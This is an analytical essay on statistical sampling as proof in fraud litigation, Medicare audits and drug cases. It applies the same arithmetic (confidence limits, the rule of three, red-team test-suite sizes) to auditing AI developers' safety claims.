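*United States ex rel. Martin v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc* (2015), a Harvard Law Review comment on the ruling, criticises the Tennessee court for relying on cases about damages to support a ruling about liability. The Supreme Court has long let juries estimate damages roughly while demanding firmer proof that the defendant did anything wrong. It explained why in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946). A wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty his own wrong has created, but until liability is proved, nobody knows that the defendant is a wrongdoer.

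The comment nevertheless defends the outcome. Once a jury finds that some of the sampled claims are fraudulent, the company is a wrongdoer, and by the reasoning in *Bigelow* it shouldn't escape liability because its fraud involved too many claims to try individually. This defence is not entirely convincing, because the illegal conduct in *Bigelow* had made exact evidence impossible to obtain. Nobody could observe the profits a business would have earned without it. Life Care's patient records could be read, although that would be expensive. A handful of false claims among 400 admissions would also show that the company had cheated, but not that it had cheated on a large scale, for which a high failure rate would be far better evidence.

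### A sample refused

Nine months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina reached the opposite result in *United States ex rel. Michaels v. Agape Senior Community, Inc.* (2015). Two former employees of Agape, a network of 24 nursing homes, accused it of billing for hospice and inpatient care that patients did not need. The two sides disagreed on the number of claims, but both figures were between 53,000 and 62,000. The court held that the whistleblowers could not use sampling and would have to prove each claim with its own evidence.

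The judge did not object to sampling in general. He described another case, in which whistleblowers accused a removals company of overstating the weight of soldiers' household goods. Most of the soldiers had unpacked long ago, so nobody could weigh their shipments again. Some goods were still in storage, and a sample of those might have been the only way to prove the fraud. In Agape's case, all the patient charts were intact. Each claim also raised its own medical question, and Agape said it might call as many as 65 doctors to testify.

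The whistleblowers' experts charged $400 an hour and needed four to nine hours per patient, so reviewing the charts of 10,166 patients would have cost between $16.2 million and $36.5 million. The government thought the whole case was worth about $25 million. At the same rates, reviewing 400 charts would have cost between $640,000 and $1.44 million.

The government's own figure came partly from a sample. It took a set of claims that it called "cherry picked", found an error rate between 20% and 60%, and projected this onto the rest. On that basis it vetoed a settlement between the whistleblowers and Agape. The judge was plainly irritated that the government could block a settlement with a method he had barred from the trial, and he urged the parties to appeal both the veto and his ruling against sampling.

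In February 2017 the regional federal appeals court upheld the veto but declined to rule on sampling, according to Justia's *United States ex rel. Michaels v. Agape Senior Community* (2017). The court had agreed to hear the sampling issue as a pure question of law, but decided it wasn't one. The trial judge had written that sampling suits some cases but not this one, and appeals courts normally leave such choices about evidence to trial judges. The National Law Review noted that the trial judge's decision therefore stood and other courts got no rule to follow.

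The whistleblowers then ran out of money. They gave up 99% of their claims and settled the rest for $275,000, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Relators Relying on Statistical Sampling Receive More Bad News*. Two years earlier the Justice Department had turned down $2.5 million. The $25 million estimate rested on hand-picked claims, so the true figure may have been much lower. There is now no way to know whether a large fraud escaped because nobody could afford to prove it, which is the outcome the Tennessee court feared.

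### Rulings since then

Trial courts still decide case by case. In 2017 a whistleblower who relied on sampling won a judgment of almost $348 million against a group of Florida nursing homes. According to JD Supra's *False Claims Act Dangers on Display*, the judge applied a $5,500 penalty to each of just 446 false claims, about $2.5 million in total, so nearly all of the judgment was trebled damages. The trial judge later set the verdict aside and an appeals court restored most of it in 2020, but they disagreed mainly about whether the faults in the paperwork mattered to payment. In July 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California refused a pharmacy chain's request to exclude the other side's sampling method (*Schmuckley et al v. Rite Aid Corporation*, 2020).

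Judges have been stricter when a prison sentence depends on the sample. A federal court in Delaware sentenced a doctor, Titus, to 20 years for illegal prescriptions after accepting the prosecution's estimate that the drugs came to 30,000 kilograms under the sentencing rules' conversion scale. The estimate was extrapolated from a sample that the judge acknowledged was not statistically valid. In 2023 the appeals court held that relying on the estimate was an error, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Ruling Highlights Burden With Statistical Sampling*.

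Another appeals court received a broader objection to mass liability in a case against the pharmacy company Omnicare. In April 2025 a jury found that Omnicare had billed the government for more than three million false claims, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Jay Clayton On The Verdict*. The judgment came to about $949 million. In *United States ex rel. Bassan v. CVS Health Corp* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the trial judge had let the jury find liability for claims "that were not proven false". The appeals court may never rule on this objection, because Omnicare and its parent company would drop their appeals under a proposed settlement worth at least $440 million, described in Mondaq's *The Long Litigation Nears An End*.

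### Employees who sue together

In a class action, one lawsuit covers many people with similar complaints. Because the claims belong to thousands of different people, a court that relies on a sample might award money to someone who suffered no wrong.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who had worked for Wal-Mart sued on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees, claiming that local managers favoured men for pay and promotion. Their evidence included statistics on pay gaps and accounts from 120 women, one for every 12,500 members of the class. A lower court had suggested holding trials for a sample of the claims and using the results to calculate what Wal-Mart owed the whole class. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart had a right to defend itself against each woman's claim, for example by showing that it had passed her over because of her record.

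Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the same court accepted a sample. Workers at a meat plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of this time, so an expert filmed some of the workers and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day for one group and just over 21 for another. The court let the workers use these averages for everyone. It reasoned that each worker could have relied on the same study if she had sued alone, since the workers did similar jobs in similar gear and Tyson had failed to keep records. The women at Wal-Mart, by contrast, worked under thousands of different managers, so one woman's treatment was weak evidence of another's.

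The court also refused to lay down a general rule for or against sampling. It said the value of statistics would depend on the "facts and circumstances particular to those cases" (quoted in the law firm Manatt's *Using Statistical Sampling in False Claims Act Cases*). Tyson lost partly because it challenged the study weakly. Vega notes that it neither asked for a hearing on whether the method was valid nor called its own expert.

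In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), the California Supreme Court overturned a verdict based on a flawed sample. A class of 260 bank employees said the bank owed them overtime. The bank said they were outside salespeople, whom the overtime rules did not cover. The trial judge heard evidence about 21 of them, decided that the bank had misclassified all 21, and concluded that it had misclassified all 260. He then used the average overtime in the sample, about 12 hours a week, to award the class about $15 million. The margin of error on that average was 43%, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 7 to 17 hours. The judge had also refused to hear the bank's evidence about employees outside the sample.

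Even if we ignore these problems, the evidence did not support the finding that all 260 employees were misclassified. By the formula for the miss probability, if a random sample of 21 contains no exceptions, there could still be as many as 33 exceptions among the 260, at 95% confidence. The sample was also not fully random, because it included the two employees who had brought the suit.

### What judges look for in a sample

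Judges rarely list the requirements a sample must meet, but their objections are consistent enough that we can infer them. A 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert*, requires American judges to decide whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Among other things, they consider whether other experts can test the method, whether it has accepted standards, and its known or potential error rate.

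Courts raise random selection most often. The Tennessee court discussed a 1998 Oklahoma case in which the judge refused to let whistleblowers extrapolate from several existing audits of a billing company. One audit had begun with a request that invited the auditor to find fraud, and the charts in another were not typical. The samples were also small and covered different years, during which the billing rules had changed.

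A sample must also be large enough for the conclusion drawn from it. The 21 employees in *Duran* would have been plenty to show that the bank had misclassified many people, but they were too few to set the amount it owed. Similarly, the auditor who finds six false claims among 24 would estimate that the whole portfolio contains 60, but she can be 95% confident only that it contains at least 29. A penalty for 60 claims might be twice what the developer deserves, so a court will want to see the margin of error as well as the estimate.

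Courts also ask whether the items are alike. In one case a jury found a doctor liable for 3,544 false claims although the parties went through only 37 of them at trial, because he conceded that the referrals and services were the same each time. Agape's patients differed, and its whistleblowers lost. A statistician might find this requirement odd, because a random sample estimates a total well even when the items differ. The range of about five percentage points for 400 admissions allows for any mixture of sound and unsound bills. Similarity matters for drawing a conclusion about a particular item that nobody has checked. The judges who insist on it are in effect asking about individual claims, while the Tennessee court was asking about the total.

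Finally, the defendant must have a real chance to answer. In *Duran* the judge denied the defendant that chance. But a full answer can cancel out the time saved by sampling. Agape warned that even if the court allowed a sample, it would present medical evidence on every claim, so the trial would be hardly any shorter. A court could let the defendant attack the sample and present a limited number of unsampled claims of its own choosing, but the court would have to explain why the limit was fair.

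### Tablets and repeated crimes

Criminal courts demand more certainty than civil ones, yet they have relied on samples in drug cases for many years. If the police seize 1,000 tablets, a laboratory is unlikely to test them all. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has published guidelines on how many to test. The analyst first separates tablets that look different into groups and then draws at random from each group. The guidelines include tables based on the hypergeometric formula, which also gives the auditor's chance of missing every false claim. The figures below come from that formula and apply when every tested tablet contains the drug.

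| Tablets in the group | Tests for 95% confidence that at least 50% contain the drug | At least 70% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 |

Twenty-eight positive tests therefore support the statement that at least 900 of the 1,000 tablets are drugs. If one of the 28 is negative, the analyst has to test more tablets or make a weaker statement. The prosecutor chooses the column she needs. If the sentence depends on whether the defendant had more than 400 tablets' worth of the drug, five tests may be enough.

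Sampling works well for drug tablets because the law doesn't treat each tablet as a separate crime. The defendant is guilty of possessing the drug, and the number of tablets affects only the sentence, so it doesn't matter which tablets are fake. Tablets from one batch also tend to have the same contents. The doctor's prescriptions in *Titus* also counted towards a total weight, but each had gone to a different patient, and some may have been proper.

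If someone in England or Wales is accused of stealing from an employer 200 times, a jury can't sensibly consider 200 separate charges, so prosecutors have long picked a few typical ones, known as sample counts or specimen counts. For a time, judges sentenced defendants as if a conviction on these proved the whole pattern. The Court of Appeal stopped this in *R v Kidd* (1997), holding that a judge may not punish a defendant for offences that he has neither admitted nor been convicted of.

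This left persistent offenders with sentences that reflected only a fraction of what they had done. Parliament responded with the Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004, which lets a judge order a two-stage trial if there are too many charges for a jury to try and the ones it does try can fairly stand as samples of the others. The jury decides the sample charges, and if it convicts, the judge can try the rest without a jury. The sample makes the second stage simpler, but somebody still has to look at the evidence on every charge.

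American courts have tried something similar in civil cases, called a bellwether trial. A jury decides a small group of claims, and the result helps both sides settle the others. The judge in Agape's case had planned one for 38 patients. Vega suggests combining this with sampling. A bellwether trial would first have to show that the company had a general fraudulent practice and that its claims were probably alike. The government could then use a sample to prove liability for the rest, but only if it couldn't feasibly prove them one by one. This would meet the Harvard comment's objection about treating a defendant as a wrongdoer too early, but it requires an additional trial, which whistleblowers such as those who sued Agape may not be able to afford.

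### Totals and individual claims

The case for sample proof is strongest when the alternative is no proof at all. A company that submits 150,000 claims has chosen to operate on that scale. If it can insist on a separate inquiry into each one, the penalties for false claims become unenforceable in practice. A sample may also give a more accurate estimate than a full review, because experts who read 400 charts carefully will probably make fewer mistakes per chart than experts who hurry through 54,000.

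The developer may be innocent on any given claim, and the usual standard of proof doesn't combine well with sampling. A civil claimant must show that her allegation is more likely true than not. Suppose a very large sample establishes beyond serious doubt that 60% of the 240 claims are false. Each unchecked claim is then more likely false than true, so a court that took them one at a time would hold the developer liable for all of them, including the 40% that are sound. If the sample had shown 40%, the same court would hold it liable for none of them. Neither result is sensible. The sample is good evidence for the total number of false claims, 144 in the first case and 96 in the second, and a court that uses it has to be willing to rule on that total.

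Whether that is fair depends on whether the ruling's consequences attach to particular claims or only to the total. In the Life Care case, one company owed money to one government. If the penalty is $5,500 per false claim and 77,000 claims are false, the company owes the same amount whichever 77,000 they are, so an error about a particular claim harms nobody as long as the total is right. In the Wal-Mart case, the money would have gone to individual women, and a correct total could still have paid some who had lost nothing while giving others too little. The objection that "this claim may be true" is therefore much stronger in a case like Wal-Mart.

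For the same reason, a sample could support a fine on an AI developer but not an order to withdraw particular model variants. If six of the 24 sampled claims are false, the regulator can estimate how many others are false and perhaps fine the developer for them. But it has no basis for banning variant 7, which it has not tested, while leaving variant 8 on sale.

The AI dispute most like the nursing-home cases would be one over fines for each false declaration. The False Claims Act might apply if a developer sold models to a federal agency and certified each one as meeting a safety standard. But a portfolio of 240 claims is small for these lawsuits. In a 1993 Massachusetts case, the judge accepted that the government's statistical projections were valid and still went through all 676 claims individually. If computing for 240 capability tests costs about $1 million and the fines could reach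 hundreds of millions, a judge might well tell the regulator to check every claim. The regulator's best answer would be that specialists' time is scarcer than money, or that some of the model variants no longer exist.

Disputes about what a model did in use would involve far larger numbers. Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will direct suicidal users to help, and a regulator wants to penalise the developer for every conversation in which the chatbot failed to. There may be ten million relevant conversations, too many to read, but a random sample of 2,000 would estimate the failure rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to set a fine. If the users sued instead, each would have to show that the chatbot had failed her and that this had caused harm. A 6% failure rate would not prove that for any particular user, so she would need the log of her own conversation.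 If the developer had deleted its logs, she could argue from *Tyson* that the missing evidence was the developer's fault, but she would still have to persuade a court that her conversation was like the ones in the sample.

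## What may an authority do when sampled items fail?

Suppose the auditor checks 36 of the 240 claims at random and finds that two are false. The developer will have to correct or withdraw those two, but it is less clear what should happen to the 204 unchecked claims. The auditor could leave them alone, check more of them, estimate how many are false and make the developer pay for that number, or refuse all 240 until the developer has gone through them again.

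### Four responses to a failure

Correcting only the failed claims is the easiest response, and the developer can hardly object to it, because the auditor has proved everything she acts on. It suits a slip that could not have happened elsewhere, such as two test reports filed under each other's names. It is weak as a general policy because it carries no penalty, and so deters nobody, and because it leaves errors in the unchecked claims uncorrected. Two failures in a sample of 36 suggest about 11 more among those claims.

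Widening the sample makes sense when the failures could mean either a couple of isolated mistakes or a widespread fault, and the auditor has the resources for more checks. She might draw another 36 claims at random, which would improve her estimate for the whole portfolio. To find more faults of the same kind, it would be better to check every claim in the affected family, much as the US trademark office does after a failed audit.

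Extrapolation lets an authority act on false claims it hasn't found. As in court, it needs a random draw and suits fines and repayments better than decisions about particular items. American law adds a condition when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, seeks repayment from doctors and hospitals. According to CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), a 2003 act forbids extrapolation unless there is a sustained or high level of error, or CMS has tried to educate the biller and failed. Evidence of such a level can include an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review, a history of faulty billing, or allegations by employees. Two failures in 36 checks, or about 6%, would be far below 50%.

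Rejecting the whole portfolio is the right response when a single false claim is intolerable, or when the failures show that nobody should rely on the developer's testing. The developer must then re-examine all 240 claims before the auditor will look at them again, although rejection doesn't mean that every claim is false. If only 13 are false, rejection also delays 227 sound claims. The auditor can delay fewer by rejecting only one family of claims, or only those that could involve mass casualties.

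### How Medicare audits its insurers

CMS has spent more than fifteen years trying to replace the first of these responses with extrapolation in its audits of private insurers. People entitled to Medicare can choose a private plan, called a Medicare Advantage plan, instead of the government's own. More than half now do, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications*. CMS pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, and the amount is higher for members with serious illnesses because their care usually costs more. Insurers declare their members' diagnoses themselves, so they have a reason to declare too many.

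CMS picks a sample of members and asks the insurer for medical records that support their diagnoses. If the records don't support a diagnosis, CMS treats the extra payment for it as an overpayment. Federal estimates put such overpayments at about $17 billion a year, according to *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), a memo from the acting head of CMS's audit group. Audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, but the last significant recovery from CMS's audits was for 2007 payments.

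If CMS checks 200 members from a list of 20,000 and the insurer repays only the overpayments found in that sample, CMS recovers roughly 1% of the overpayments on the list. Extrapolating from the sample to the whole list can recover far more. The health department's inspector general, who runs separate audits, extrapolated from a sample to estimate nearly $200 million in net overpayments on a contract that covered some 485,000 members of the insurer Humana. Humana vigorously disputed the finding, according to MMIT's *Humana Disputes OIG's Audit, Questions Use of Sampling*.

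In a final rule, CMS (2023) announced that it would extrapolate its own findings for payments from 2018 onwards, using any statistically valid method. For 2011 to 2017, it would collect only the overpayments it had found in the samples, as the blog Health Law Advisor explains.

CMS followed this in May 2025 with a plan to clear its backlog. Under the plan, CMS would audit every eligible contract, finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 sooner, and sample between 35 and 200 members per contract. The audits for 2019 alone cover about 550 contracts, according to Groom Law Group. The plan also cut the time for submitting records from five months to three, but CMS restored the five months after insurers complained.

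CMS combines directed and random selection. Its *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) describes two statistical models that predict which members' payments an audit would reduce most. CMS keeps only members whom at least one model ranks in the top quarter across all eligible contracts, then draws 35, 50, 100 or 200 of a contract's remaining members at random, depending on how many remain. It can therefore concentrate on suspicious cases and still calculate a valid estimate, provided it projects the result only onto the list it drew from.

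CMS also tries not to count false alarms. If the first coder finds that a record doesn't support a diagnosis, a second coder reviews it, and a third reviews it if the first two disagree.

### The dispute over the adjuster

CMS calculates the extra payment for each illness from bills in traditional Medicare, where hardly anyone checks the diagnoses against medical records. The insurers' main complaint was that this makes the payments too low for a plan whose diagnoses are all correct.

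Suppose a person with diabetes costs $3,000 a year more than a person without it, but a tenth of the people recorded as diabetic in traditional Medicare don't have the disease. The average extra cost of a person recorded as diabetic is then $2,700, and CMS pays insurers that amount for each diabetic they declare. An insurer with the same error rate declares 100 diabetics, of whom 90 have the disease, and receives $270,000, which equals the extra cost of those 90. If an audit strikes out the ten unsupported diagnoses, the insurer keeps $243,000 and is $27,000 short.

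In 2012 CMS accepted this argument and promised to reduce any extrapolated amount by a "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare. In 2018 it proposed to drop the adjuster, citing its own study, which found that the errors did not affect payments. Insurers obtained the data and submitted analyses criticising the study. In the 2023 rule CMS stopped relying on the study but still dropped the adjuster, for other reasons.

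An AI regulator could run into the same difficulty. If it set a tolerable failure rate from developers' own unaudited reports and then measured failures with much stricter checks, a developer no worse than average would fail. The regulator would need to use the same standard for both or allow for the difference.

### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

On 25 September 2025 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, vacated the 2023 rule in a case that Humana had brought. He held that CMS hadn't given the public fair notice of the arguments it used in the final rule. An American agency must normally publish a proposal and let people comment on it, and the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of that proposal. CMS had proposed to drop the adjuster because of its study and because it thought it unfair to give an allowance only to audited plans. In the final rule it relied instead on the arguments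 that the law doesn't require the adjuster in audits and that another adjustment made it unnecessary.

Humana had also argued that dropping the adjuster was arbitrary and that applying the rule back to 2018 was unlawfully retroactive, but the judge did not decide either point. He also did not find that sampling was invalid or that CMS could never extrapolate from a sample. The actuarial firm Milliman notes that the underlying dispute over extrapolation remains unresolved.

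The government appealed on 21 November 2025. Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* that a panel of the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court heard the case on 5 October 2026 and seemed to doubt that CMS had followed the proper steps. CMS's August 2026 instructions mention the appeal but no replacement rule.

CMS has continued the audits, starting those for 2020 in March 2026 and those for 2021 in May, and publishing the instructions for 2024 in August. It still designs the samples so that it can extrapolate from them. For 2024, however, it has for now gone back to collecting only the overpayments it finds among the sampled members, and it reserves the right to collect extrapolated amounts later if the law permits. The inspector general had already completed some extrapolated audits for 2018 and 2019, and the law firm Mintz (2025) points out that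 insurers who repaid those amounts did so under a rule that no longer exists.

This ruling was possible only because CMS dropped the adjuster and didn't explain its new reasons before making the rule final. An authority that intends to extrapolate should therefore publish its method and reasons, and invite objections, before it draws the first sample.

### Between 4 and 32 false claims

Two failures in 36 checks is a rate of 5.6%, which gives a point estimate of 13 false claims among the 240, but the true number could be quite different. To find a lower limit, the auditor calculates, for each possible number of false claims, how often a sample of 36 would include two or more of them. This happens 6% of the time with three false claims and 11% of the time with four. If she is willing to be wrong in at most 10% of cases, she can rule out three but not four, so her lower limit is four. For the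 upper limit, she calculates how often a sample would include two or fewer. This happens 9% of the time with 33 false claims and just over 10% of the time with 32, so her upper limit is 32.

| False claims among 240, after 2 failures in 36 | One-sided 90% confidence | One-sided 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | at least 4 | at least 3 |
| Point estimate | 13 | 13 |
| Upper limit | at most 32 | at most 37 |

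Suppose the penalty is $1 million per false claim. A regulator who used the point estimate would fine the developer $13 million. But if only six claims were false, 22% of samples would still contain two or more failures, and in those cases the developer would pay more than double what it owed. If the regulator used the 90% lower limit instead, the fine would be $4 million, which is very unlikely to be too much.

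CMS takes this approach with doctors and hospitals. Its 2019 guidance tells contractors to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval in most situations. The demand is then "very likely less than the true amount of overpayment", and CMS can recover a reasonable sum without paying for the large sample that a precise estimate would need. Contractors may still demand the point estimate if it is precise enough and they have sound statistical reasons. Demanding the lower limit seems fair, because the authority chooses the sample size and so should accept a lower sum when the sample is small. It also leaves the accused less to argue about in court, where judges look closely at the margin of error.

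States sometimes do the same. In a worked example from Iowa HHS's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023), auditors find errors in 15% of the dollars sampled. They subtract the margin of error, 4.18 percentage points, and apply the remaining 10.82% to payments of $1.7 million. The provider owes $183,940 instead of $255,000.

Even the lower limit can be too high. According to CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), both it and the point estimate can exceed the total that Medicare paid when the true error rate is high. Nobody can owe back more than they received, so an authority would presumably have to cap the demand at that amount.

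CMS uses the lower limit differently for insurers. In the 2024 method, it only determines whether CMS may extrapolate. If the lower end of the 90% interval for the average error is above zero, the extrapolated overpayment is the full point estimate. An insurer's sample can contain overpayments and still fail this test, because underpayments can offset them. In the running example, nothing offsets a false claim, so any failure would put the lower limit above zero, and the developer would pay for 13 claims instead of four.

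A decision about safety calls for the upper limit instead. Suppose a regulator will allow a release if no more than 24 of the 240 claims are false, leaving aside those about catastrophic risks. The lower limit and the point estimate are both well below 24. But there could be as many as 32 false claims, or 30 after the developer corrects the two the auditor found, so she hasn't shown that the portfolio meets the standard. Relying on the lower limit here would give the developer the benefit of the doubt at the expense of anyone the models might harm.

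The same sample can therefore justify a fine for four false claims and a refusal to release models because there may be 32. These decisions are consistent because the regulator wants to avoid punishing the developer for true claims when it sets the fine, and to avoid relying on false claims when it decides whether to release the models.

Both sides may have a reason to want a larger sample, because more checks narrow the gap between the limits. If the auditor checks another 36 claims at random and two of them fail, she has four failures in 72 checks. The point estimate is still 13, but the 90% limits are now about 7 and 23. The regulator could raise the fine from $4 million to $7 million, and the extra $3 million would probably pay for the additional checks. The portfolio would also just meet the standard for release.

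### Looking for the cause

These limits depend only on the number of failures. The auditor can usually learn more by finding out why the two claims failed. Suppose both were cyber claims, the only ones in her sample. She finds in the logs that a script stopped every cyber test after ten minutes, before any model had time to complete an attack. The developer used the script for all 20 variants, so none of the 20 cyber claims has proper evidence. If she reruns the tests and all 20 claims fail, the point estimate of 13 was too low.

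The script doesn't affect the other 11 domains, where her 34 checks found nothing wrong. She can be 90% confident only that at most 13 of the 220 claims there are false. Even that slightly overstates her confidence, because she decided how to separate the cyber claims from the rest after seeing where the failures were.

A different cause would call for a different response. If an employee had copied the wrong variant number into two reports, the auditor would look at that employee's other reports. If the developer had invented the two results, the auditor would have reason to distrust every claim, including some she had checked only by reading the documents. The sample contains two failures out of 36 in all three cases, so she couldn't tell them apart from the failure count alone.

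The developer usually knows most about the cause, but it has an interest in a narrow explanation, and nearly any failure looks like a one-off once explained. The auditor can test the explanation by checking a few other claims that it implies are false and a few that it implies are unaffected. If the developer blames the script, for example, a claim that never involved the script should pass. The auditor has little reason to trust the remaining claims more than the two that failed until she has done this.

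### Drawing again until the sample is clean

A developer that fails an audit may say the draw was unlucky and ask for another. Suppose the auditor uses the plan with 52 checks, under which a portfolio with 12 false claims has a 5% chance of passing. If she draws again each time the portfolio fails, and nothing in it changes, its chance of passing at least once is 22% after five draws, 40% after ten, and more than 50% after 14. The final report could truthfully state that 52 random checks found no failures, and a reader who didn't know about the earlier draws would think the chance of missing 12 false claims had been 5%.

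Correcting the failures between draws improves the portfolio but doesn't restore the assurance. Once the developer has corrected seven of the 12 false claims, each new draw has a 29% chance of missing all five that remain, so the developer can keep requesting draws until one finds no failures. It could do the same less visibly by hiring several auditors and publishing only the report of the one who found nothing.

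A second sample is fair if the developer has found the cause of the failures, checked all 240 claims and corrected the errors it found, because the auditor is then sampling a different portfolio. She should still publish the earlier failures, which are evidence of how carefully the developer works. If she wants to allow for bad luck, she can fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one stricter. To allow three attempts and keep the overall chance of passing a portfolio with 12 false claims at no more than 5%, she can allow each attempt a third of that risk, which takes 68 checks per attempt instead of 52.

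## How much testing does a single AI safety claim need?

An auditor who gives a model 300 varied prompts and gets no harmful answers can be 95% confident that the model gives harmful answers to no more than about 1% of such prompts. She needs about 3,000 prompts to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The work an audit takes therefore depends on both how many claims she picks and how thoroughly she tests each one. At 3,000 prompts per claim, she would have to collect and score 72,000 answers to check 24 claims, and 720,000 to check all 240.

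### Claims that an outsider can't check

More testing doesn't help if nobody can tell what a claim means or how the developer tested it. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether an outsider could confirm each one using only the information published with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) could clearly be confirmed this way. The main problems with the rest were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to the setting where the developer ran it.

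The claim "Variant 7 is robust against misuse in cyberattacks" is too vague to test. "Variant 7 solves fewer than 5% of the tasks in our cyber test" is clear, but the auditor still needs to know what tools the model had and how many attempts it got at each task. If the developer publishes those details but keeps the tasks secret, she still can't repeat the test.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found much the same with a different method. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from the benchmarking project HELM. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

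Moshood and colleagues could test about half of the claims they extracted, a higher share than Chaudhury's, but they were allowed to write their own prompts. An auditor who writes her own prompts can often make a vague claim testable by supplying the missing details. The developer can then object that she has tested her own version of the claim.

Uncheckable claims also complicate sampling. If the auditor replaces any she draws with other claims, a developer can protect a false claim by wording it vaguely. If she counts them as failures, hardly any portfolio will pass, since at Chaudhury's rate only about 5 of 24 sampled claims would be checkable. It seems better to require every line of the sampling frame to state the test, settings, scoring rule and threshold before she draws the sample.

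### The rule of three

Suppose variant 7 gives a harmful answer to a share p of some kind of prompt. If the auditor tries n of these prompts, chosen independently, the chance that she sees no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that she can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

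p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no prompts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. That limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and about 0.3% for 1,000. The same calculation applies to a very long list of claims, where 29 checks with no failures were enough to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

The rule is common in medicine. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for estimating the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered. If 300 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the drug may still cause liver failure in as many as one patient in 100. People can easily mistake this upper limit for an estimate of the risk. A trial of 60 patients gives an upper limit of 5% for every side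 effect that didn't occur, including many that the drug never causes.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Thoroughness matters in AI testing too, because if the scoring software recognises only half of the harmful answers, 300 clean results give an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%.

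### What eight test suites can show

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to those 313. The table shows how the numbers change with the harm rate. The last column is explained below.

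| True harm rate | Chance that 313 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% | Prompts needed to favour half the rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so a clean result on any of them is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100. None has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. These calculations use the size of each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumes rather than measures. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, mostly checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

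Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service that receives a million such requests a month would give about 1,000 harmful answers a month. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's odds. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The standard in the third column of the table is fairly easy to meet, because it requires only that the test would catch a model with a given harm rate. An auditor may also want to know whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. She can't be very sure after 299 clean prompts. A model with the higher rate had a 5% chance of producing this result and a model with the lower rate had a 22% chance, so if she began with even odds, she should now be 82% confident in the lower rate. For 10-to-1 evidence in favor of the lower rate, she needs 458 clean prompts, as shown in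 the last column.

Kaur also considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and who starts from even odds. The regulator needs evidence of 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 at 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result won't even shift the odds by a factor of two for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that harms involving biological or nuclear weapons are that rare, because nobody has measured their rates well. But if they are, the developer needs some other kind of evidence rather than a bigger set of prompts.

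Claims of improvement are even harder to establish. A developer might say that a new version cuts the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The auditor would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular suite, the chance would be only 23%.

What a single harmful answer shows depends on the claim being tested. On 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% should give about five harmful answers, and a model with a rate of 0.5% should give two or three. Seeing exactly one is about seven times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. The same result would disprove a claim that the model never gives harmful answers.

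### Why one good test can be worth thousands of prompts

An auditor learns little about rare harms from ordinary prompts because a safe model and an unsafe one respond to nearly all of them in the same way. A test is more useful if the two models would probably respond to it differently.

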